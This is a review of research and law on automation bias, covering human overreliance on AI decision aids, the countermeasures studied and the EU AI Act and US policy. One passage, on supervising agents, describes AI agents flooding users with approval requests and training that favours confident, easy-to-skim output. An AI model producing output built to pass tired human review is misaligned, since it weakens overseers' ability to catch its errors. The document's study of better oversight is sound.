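Explanations often make people agree more with an aid's recommendations. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to classify the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

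People may treat an explanation as a sign of competence without checking it. The *cost-of-checking* account, which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues developed, describes when they would have good reason to check. A check is worth doing if it takes less time than it saves on average:

time saved by a check = chance the advice is wrong × share of errors the check catches × time lost per error

In the earlier example, a five-minute check was not worth doing because it saved only a minute and a half on average. If an explanation shortens the same check to one minute, the user should start checking. But if it only persuades her that the aid is wrong one time in 100 instead of one in 20, the check will appear to save only 18 seconds, and even a one-minute check would not seem worth doing.

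An explanation therefore helps most when checking it is much easier than doing the task. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes most people a while, but anybody with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in which the AI proposed an exit and highlighted a route as its explanation. Tracing a highlighted route through a large maze is much quicker than finding one. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in hard mazes but not in easy ones, and they stopped helping when they were laborious to check.

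Many explanations in real use are not like this. A coloured patch on a scan may show which area influenced the software, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow there is a tumour. Explanations also offer little help when the aid misses an anomaly, because it gives no explanation for something it hasn't flagged.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested a common kind of explanation on 200 people. Participants judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The researchers had manipulated the AI's input so that its answers were wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw how much the car's features had contributed to the AI's answer. To check such an explanation, a person needs to know how those features affect car prices, which is the same knowledge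 the task requires.

On average, participants gave up one correct answer and corrected 0.6 wrong ones, so the AI's advice slightly lowered their accuracy. Those who found the AI's reasoning clearer switched to its answer more often, and this association was almost equally strong whether the advice was right or wrong.

Matschak and colleagues found that people who thought the AI was clear also tended to think it competent and to hold it responsible for the outcome. People who held these beliefs more strongly gave up more correct answers when the AI's advice was wrong. But among people who held them equally strongly, those who found the AI clearer gave up fewer correct answers. A clear explanation might therefore help someone spot an error while also making them feel less need to look for one.

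These links come from a questionnaire that participants completed after the task, so someone who had followed the AI might have described it as clear and competent to justify having done so. Having an explanation was only weakly correlated with giving up correct answers (0.105) or correcting wrong ones (0.039), and with 200 people both correlations could easily be due to chance. The experiment makes the psychological account plausible but does not show that explanations made decisions worse.

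Vicente and Matute note that a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. We would expect an average effect near zero if some explanations make the AI's advice easier to check and others merely reassure people.

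### A traffic light for each recommendation

A confidence display shows people how likely each recommendation is to be right, so they can focus on checking the doubtful ones. This overcomes the main weakness of a general warning, provided the scores are lower when the aid is wrong. But the display can still mislead people. In Taib's experiment, for example, the low scores on the AI's marks may have reassured readers about areas they would otherwise have investigated.

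*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such a display. The researchers called it a *nudge*, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. In their earlier trial, errors in ChatGPT's recommendations had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points.

The 72 physicians in the new trial had all received training in AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each case.

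According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was designed to be red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%.

Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is an average over six cases, three with correct recommendations and three with flawed ones, so it does not separate the nudge's effects on the two kinds. If the nudge made no difference in the cases with correct recommendations, it raised scores in the flawed cases by about 15 points on average. If it made physicians doubt some correct recommendations, the benefit in the flawed cases must have been larger.

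The physicians received the accuracy figure and the light together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. An accuracy figure alone could even increase deference, as may have happened when Schlicker's participants learned that their failing aid had been 96% accurate. The light more likely explains the gain, because it flagged which cases to doubt. It was in effect a second opinion from three other assessments, so the result is only partly evidence that drawing attention to risk makes physicians more careful.

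Inserted errors are also an easy test for this kind of light, because the models were rating mistakes that somebody else had written. In ordinary use, the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own, and GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters. The other two might often make the same mistakes, since Spiro found that language models' forecasting errors were strongly correlated. A green light on a shared mistake would make a doctor more confident without adding evidence. A trial that used the models' natural errors would show how often this happens.

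### Practising with an aid that fails

Reading that an aid can fail may have less effect than seeing it fail. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who operated a simulated process-control system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some participants saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might make mistakes.

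The people who had experienced failures went on to check more of the available information before accepting a diagnosis, but still not everything they needed to. The training did not reliably prevent them from following a wrong diagnosis, though with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction in those errors.

More checking is a better result than more distrust, because people who check a correct recommendation will usually accept it, while people who have lost faith in the aid may reject it. Bahner's measure of how much information people examined can distinguish the two, unlike a measure of only how often people agree with the aid.

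Later work confirms that seeing an AI fail changes people's behaviour, but it is less clear that it improves their judgement. In the nuclear simulation, participants who had seen the AI make an obvious mistake were much less likely to follow its false warning. Vicente and Matute cite two other studies, from 2021 and 2023, in which people who formed a poor first impression of an AI followed its advice less. They point out that a poor impression could also put people off good advice, and that attempts to encourage negative attitudes towards AI have not consistently protected people from its errors.

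Trainees also have to be able to recognise the failures. Few of Schlicker's participants noticed that their aid had got worse, because nobody told them which answers were wrong. An instructor who plants a failure can reveal it afterwards and show the trainee which evidence would have exposed it.

Classroom instruction has weaker support. In the first Qazi trial, the inserted errors lowered physicians' scores even though all of them had taken a course on language models. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the rest, the average loss among those who consulted it was closer to 20 points than to the overall 14. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not test whether the course reduced the loss. In the second trial, trained physicians who received the nudge outperformed trained physicians who did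 not, so training alone left room for improvement.

Medical schools have begun to combine teaching with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then did an exercise with a chatbot. To find out whether such an exercise works, researchers would need to compare how students who had done it and students who had not respond to both right and wrong advice, preferably some months later.

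### Arguing against the advice

The effects of training may fade, but software can challenge its users every time they receive advice. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx discuss two designs for doing this but do not test either.

A *reflection machine* asks questions about a decision aid's recommendation instead of offering another answer. It might ask a doctor why the aid made its suggestion, whether an unusual feature of the patient matters, or which other diagnosis would fit. Haselager and colleagues (2024) developed the idea for medical decisions.

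A *defeater* is a built-in signal that gives a specific reason to doubt the advice. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025) distinguish two kinds. An *undercutting* defeater challenges the basis of the advice, such as a poor-quality scan. A *rebutting* defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion, such as blood results more typical of a disease other than the one the aid diagnosed. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters as a remedy for automation bias because these show the user the contrary evidence.

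A person could defer to the second piece of software just as they deferred to the first. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a reflection machine poses less of this risk because it asks questions and does not tell people what to believe. Their argument is only partly convincing, because questions can steer people too. A doctor asked about a patient's smoking will probably think more about lung cancer than one asked about recent travel.

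Jovchevski and colleagues also accept that nobody can hold a reflective conversation when a missile attack leaves seconds to decide. They acknowledge that people may learn to click through the questions, as they do with many mandatory forms, and that too many defeaters could overwhelm people or leave them with all the work the aid was supposed to save. They suggest varying the questions and adapting them to the user's replies, but whether this would keep people engaged over months of use is an empirical question.

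One can judge a defeater by its likelihood ratio before installing it. Suppose an aid is wrong in one recommendation out of ten, and a defeater appears with 80% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones. Its likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so seeing it raises the chance that the advice is wrong from 10% to about 31%. The user should look again, but the advice is still more likely right than wrong. A defeater that appeared equally often with right and wrong advice would have a ratio of 1 and give no reason for doubt.

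An *AI devil's advocate*, which argues against every recommendation, always has this second problem. Its objection is no evidence that a recommendation is wrong, so its value depends entirely on whether people can tell a good argument from a bad one. In an experiment published in 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues gave groups of people an AI's recommendation and a language model that argued against either the recommendation or the group's majority view. They found some evidence that groups used the AI more appropriately when the model challenged its recommendation.

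A language model can write a persuasive case against a correct diagnosis as easily as against a wrong one. A hospital that tried using one as a devil's advocate would therefore also need to count how often its doctors abandoned correct recommendations.

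## What can organisations and the law do?

An organisation can count mistakes across hundreds of staff, while one doctor or operator sees too few to notice a pattern. It also decides who looks at each case, what they see beforehand and how long they have. These choices can protect people's judgement without relying on each person to resist the decision aid's influence. Each takes time or money, or reduces accuracy, and much of the evidence for them comes from settings without AI.

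### A second reader who sees neither answer

In *independent double reading*, two people judge the same case without seeing each other's answers, and someone settles any disagreement. Swedish breast screening traditionally works this way. When an AI is involved, the second reader should not see its output either. Barot favours a related arrangement in which a person and an AI judge separately and a third party resolves their disagreements, ideally without knowing which answer came from the AI.

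In the earlier example, an operator finds 70% of unflagged anomalies without an aid but only 30% with one. If two such operators miss anomalies independently, they find 51% between them when both use the aid and 79% when only one does. In Skitka's study, pairs of students who watched one screen with the same aid made no fewer errors than students working alone.

Extra readers can even make matters worse if they share a bias and the majority decides. If each of three readers has a probability p of being right about a case, the chance that at least two are right is

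p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three readers each have an independent 40% chance of spotting an anomaly, a majority of them will spot it only 35% of the time. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found this effect in data from students who looked for cancerous "blast" cells in pictures of white blood cells. When only 10% of the pictures showed a blast cell, individual students missed 51% of them, and majority votes of seven students missed more. Double reading avoids this problem if one reader's suspicion is enough to trigger another look.

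The main drawback of double reading is the extra labour. It doubles the number of readings, and resolving disagreements takes further work. If each reader wrongly suspects 10% of healthy patients, independently of the other, they will disagree about 18% of healthy patients. The Swedish MASAI trial reduced the number of readings by 44% by reserving the second radiologist for the examinations its AI scored as highest risk. But this leaves only one reader for the examinations the AI scores as lower risk, which is where omission errors occur.

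A hospital could send a random sample of unflagged examinations to a second reader who does not see the AI's score. This would be a slow way to measure missed cancers. With the example screening aid, only 2 of 893 unflagged patients have cancer, so a sample of 1,000 would include about two patients with cancer.

### Evidence the AI does not process

Two people who independently review the same faulty data may both be wrong. An organisation can guard against this by keeping one source of evidence that the AI cannot access. The *Royal Majesty*'s second navigation receiver was such a source, but the ship's officers treated it as a backup instead of using it to check the first. In Agarwal's study of radiologists, access to the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved accuracy on average, while access to the AI's predictions did not.

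Withholding data from an AI can make its predictions less accurate. Suppose that giving an AI the clinical history would raise the accuracy of final decisions by 1 percentage point in normal use. Suppose also that when the AI malfunctions, doctors are right 30 percentage points more often if they have a history the AI has not processed. Withholding the history is then worthwhile only if the AI malfunctions in more than about 3% of cases, although a lower rate could be enough if errors during a malfunction are especially harmful. A separate sensor avoids this trade-off but costs money to buy and maintain.

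Most of the evidence for using an independent source comes from accidents, which show what went wrong without one but not how often one would help. Someone also has to compare the sources routinely. A second AI could do part of this work, since a single dissenting AI can reduce a panel's influence, but a model trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes as the first.

### Inserted test cases

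Airport security services test screeners during ordinary work. Their software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. This measures how many threats screeners miss, and it also means they see threats more often.

In a 2026 field experiment, Epping and colleagues examined how the mix of test cases affects people's judgement. On a crowdsourcing app, 290 people competed for small prizes by looking for blast cells in pictures. They had no AI advice, so the experiment concerns the low-prevalence effect, not automation bias. A third of the pictures were test cases, and the app revealed the right answer after each one. Blast cells appeared in either 20% or 50% of the test cases, depending on the group, and in 20% of the other pictures for every group.

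When blast cells appeared in half of the test cases, participants missed fewer of them in the other pictures but raised more false alarms. The test cases therefore seem to have changed the participants' criterion. One likely reason is that the prizes depended only on answers to the test cases, so participants gained by using a criterion that suited those cases. The extra test cases also raised the overall share of blast cells from 20% to 30%, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of this increase from that of the feedback.

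Some participants gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, which allowed the researchers to correct their answers afterwards. They averaged the answers of nine people and adjusted the result with the formula

log of corrected odds = α × log of original odds + β

The researchers chose α and β so that the corrected answers to the test cases would fit the truth as closely as possible. If α is 1 and β is the natural logarithm of 4, for example, the correction quadruples the odds and turns an estimate of 30% into 63%. In the groups where 20% of the test cases were blast cells, pooled yes-or-no answers missed about 28% of blast cells, while the corrected probabilities missed about 9% and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other cells. Correcting each person's answers separately worked much less well, perhaps because each person had seen too few test cases.

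Epping and colleagues recommend two sets of test cases. One should contain the same share of targets as real work, to measure performance accurately. The other can contain more, to counteract people's tendency to miss targets. This second set would be expensive in cancer screening. If 5 patients in 1,000 have cancer, a hospital would need to add the following numbers of test images, all showing cancer.

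| Intended share of images with cancer | Test images per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| 2% | 15 |
| 10% | 106 |
| 50% | 990 |

Reaching 50% would almost double the radiologists' workload, and they would probably recall more healthy women. Fewer test cases would still be useful for measurement, but to measure automation bias they must include some in which the aid is wrong or silent. A reader who catches 35 of 50 such cases in a year could have a true catch rate anywhere from roughly 57% to 83%, so a hospital would need to combine many readers' results to detect a modest change. The hospital must also remove each test case before anyone acts on it as if the patient were real.

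### Practice without the aid

People who always work with an aid get less practice at the judgements they will need when it fails. An employer can require them to do some cases alone. In the earlier example, an operator finds 70 of 100 anomalies by herself and 86 with the aid. If she handles one case in ten without it, she finds about 84 on average. Practising on old cases with known answers would avoid this loss and let an instructor point out mistakes, but it takes paid time, and staff may behave differently when nothing is at stake.

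The colonoscopy study suggests that regular practice might help, but it did not test how much would be enough.

### Monitoring from the centre

A single user may not notice that an aid is getting worse, as most of Schlicker's physicians did not. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend that hospitals monitor their AI centrally. They expect an AI's accuracy to decline as patients, scanners and scanning methods change. They advise checking every model at least once a year and, where possible, continuously comparing its output with radiologists' reports.

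Their example is an AI that looks for bleeding in the brain and has become less accurate. The hospital's combined records might show that the errors come from one scanner and began after a software update. A radiologist who reads a few scans from each machine would be unlikely to work this out.

The societies also want hospitals to track scans that the AI failed to process. This matters for omission errors, because a doctor could mistake a missing result for a reassuring one.

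Comparing the AI with radiologists' final reports can understate how often they disagree, because the radiologists may already have moved towards its answers. In the earlier heart-sound example, when the aid's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, its disagreement with doctors' first judgements rose from 26% to 44% of cases. If the doctors switch to the aid's answer in 60% of disagreements, its disagreement with their final answers rises only from about 10% to 18%.

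Brady and colleagues expect that a continuous monitoring system would be too expensive for most institutions to build. A registry shared between hospitals might be cheaper. Annual checks cost less, but a fault could go unnoticed for months.

Central records can also show where an aid is worth using. When an AI checks for collapsed lungs, a smaller share of its alerts are false among hospital inpatients, who have the condition more often, than among all patients. Restricting it to inpatients would give radiologists fewer false alerts to resist, but other patients would lose its help.

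### When oversight wears people down

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. It works as a decision aid only when it stops to ask its user for approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires.

An AI agent can produce plans, explanations and actions faster than anybody can review them. It may also ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention to what they are approving. Users also do less of the work themselves, so their skills fade and they become worse at spotting mistakes. This extends Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators to people who supervise software.

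Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger that Bainbridge's operators did not face. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and use it to train the next version of the agent. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce more of it, even if nobody intends this.

The position paper does not test this loop. Its evidence includes programmers' own accounts of struggling to stay attentive and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That study is weak evidence of whether they would catch an agent's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that judging a web page is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. This is a good reason to expect supervision to be difficult,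 but it does not prove that people will get worse at it.

Several of their proposals would reduce the number of approvals. Developers could limit what an agent may do alone, automate checks that need no human judgement, and group related actions into one review. Suppose a user spends 100 minutes a day on 200 requests, or 30 seconds on each. If only 20 need her judgement, she could spend five minutes on each in the same time. The benefit depends on choosing the right 20, because she will no longer see the rest.

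They also propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. The person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from approving it or have to meet an output target. Employers could monitor how long reviews take and how often people reject the agent's proposals. The rejection rate may fall because the agent has improved, so employers can also plant known errors in its output. If people miss more of these errors over time, their supervision is getting worse. A missed error could trigger a break or retraining.

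Such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that managers could use the data to judge staff performance. Employees might also game the measures, perhaps by waiting a minute before clicking "approve". A more basic problem, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), is that close supervision can defeat the purpose of an agent, which is to work autonomously.

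### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in education, credit scoring and criminal justice, as well as safety components of regulated products. Under Article 14, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them. The article's original wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers both failures in this report. Overseers must be able to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias.

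Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as education and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the 2027 date for the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

The dates come from an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers adopted in July 2026 partly because the technical standards were late. By October, the standards bodies had published one of them, on quality management. The amendment also weakened a staff training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

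Article 14(5) of the Act, reproduced by DATUREX, bars organisations from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not require either person to work without seeing the match. If each would wrongly accept a lookalike 60% of the time, both would accept it 36% of the time, or more often if the same features misled them both. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

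### Can a duty to be aware be enforced?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine whether authorities could enforce the awareness clause, which requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to enable awareness. They argue that a measure fails this requirement if it does not make people aware of the bias, because Article 14 also requires human oversight to be effective. On this reading, a provider could not comply just by putting a warning in the instructions that nobody notices, even though it could argue that the warning enables awareness.

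Criminal courts regularly decide what someone intended, so the duty is not unenforceable merely because awareness is a state of mind. It is harder to prove that automation bias caused a particular decision, because a person who accepts one wrong recommendation may have checked it carefully and made an honest mistake. Repeating the situation as an experiment would be slow and expensive, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses. An expert could examine the staff's training, or use the system's records to see whether staff approved cases too quickly to have read them.

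A court may also need to know what the right decision was. Suppose a company's AI selects 30% of female applicants and 40% of male applicants for interview. The ratio is 75%, below the 80% minimum that the AI's provider has set for fairness. A supervisor who accepts the list may have deferred to the AI or judged the selection fair for other reasons. Inserted test cases could help where the right answer is clear, as with a known tumour, but not where people disagree about what is fair.

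Even if courts could enforce the duty, awareness alone might not change behaviour much. Warnings only partly protected people in the experiments, and planted errors misled the physicians in Qazi's study despite their training. A notice in a manual would probably help less than those warnings or that training did.

Providers control the design of the system, but the organisations that use it control workloads, staffing and training, which also affect automation bias. The Act requires those organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this requirement does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the duty of awareness should extend to these organisations wherever they control the causes of the bias. In the opinion article *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight depends on relationships between colleagues.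 Confident AI output may discourage people from asking one another for advice, and a rule about one person and one machine does not address this.

Stricter enforcement could itself cause harm. A provider might protect itself by encouraging users to doubt every output, and users would then reject good recommendations, to the detriment of the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk to preserve human control. They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on all the relevant biases, including the tendency to reject good advice. Testing each oversight arrangement with its actual users would be the most rigorous approach, but they doubt that regulators would impose the expense on every high-risk system.

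These duties may not apply to some systems at all. A provider can decide for itself that a system is not high-risk, for instance because it only checks a completed human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. Automation bias could lead the reviewer to accept the system's output with little scrutiny.

### When a score amounts to a decision

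Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, people generally have a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. In its SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if it is decisive for what the bank does next. This test does not depend on what the bank's employees were aware of. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, it can be met even when an employee has real authority to decide otherwise. An organisation could therefore follow Article 14 of the AI Act, make its staff aware of automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

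This test is easier to apply, because records can show how closely outcomes follow a score. But if the score is very accurate, close agreement does not prove deference, and a bank that set a quota for overriding the score might just encourage arbitrary decisions. The right also has exceptions, including when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards permits it, or the person consents.

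### Medical software and military targeting in the United States

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations and meets certain other conditions. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption.

The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on the exemption identified automation bias as a particular concern when a decision is urgent or the software gives a single answer. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and became more lenient towards software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. People who are able to review the evidence may still not do so, as Skitka's students showed.

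The US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, applies to systems that can select or attack targets with varying degrees of human control. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks possible attacks. They think officials have neglected such software because a person still authorises the use of force. But the software may already have determined which targets that person considers, and the person may not have time to check them.

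Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to make a named individual accountable for each attack that relies on AI-generated targets, and to require careful human review of each target at every stage. They also call for records of the AI's reasoning, legal reviews, more testing and better training. Naming somebody responsible might discourage careless approval, although the pilots in Mosier's study did not perform significantly better when researchers made them accountable. Requiring careful review does little to help an operator who has a minute to decide and no independent information, like the Patriot crew in Kuwait. The policy would offer more protection if it also required commanders to provide enough time and a separate source of evidence, but in combat the delay could get people killed if the threat is real.
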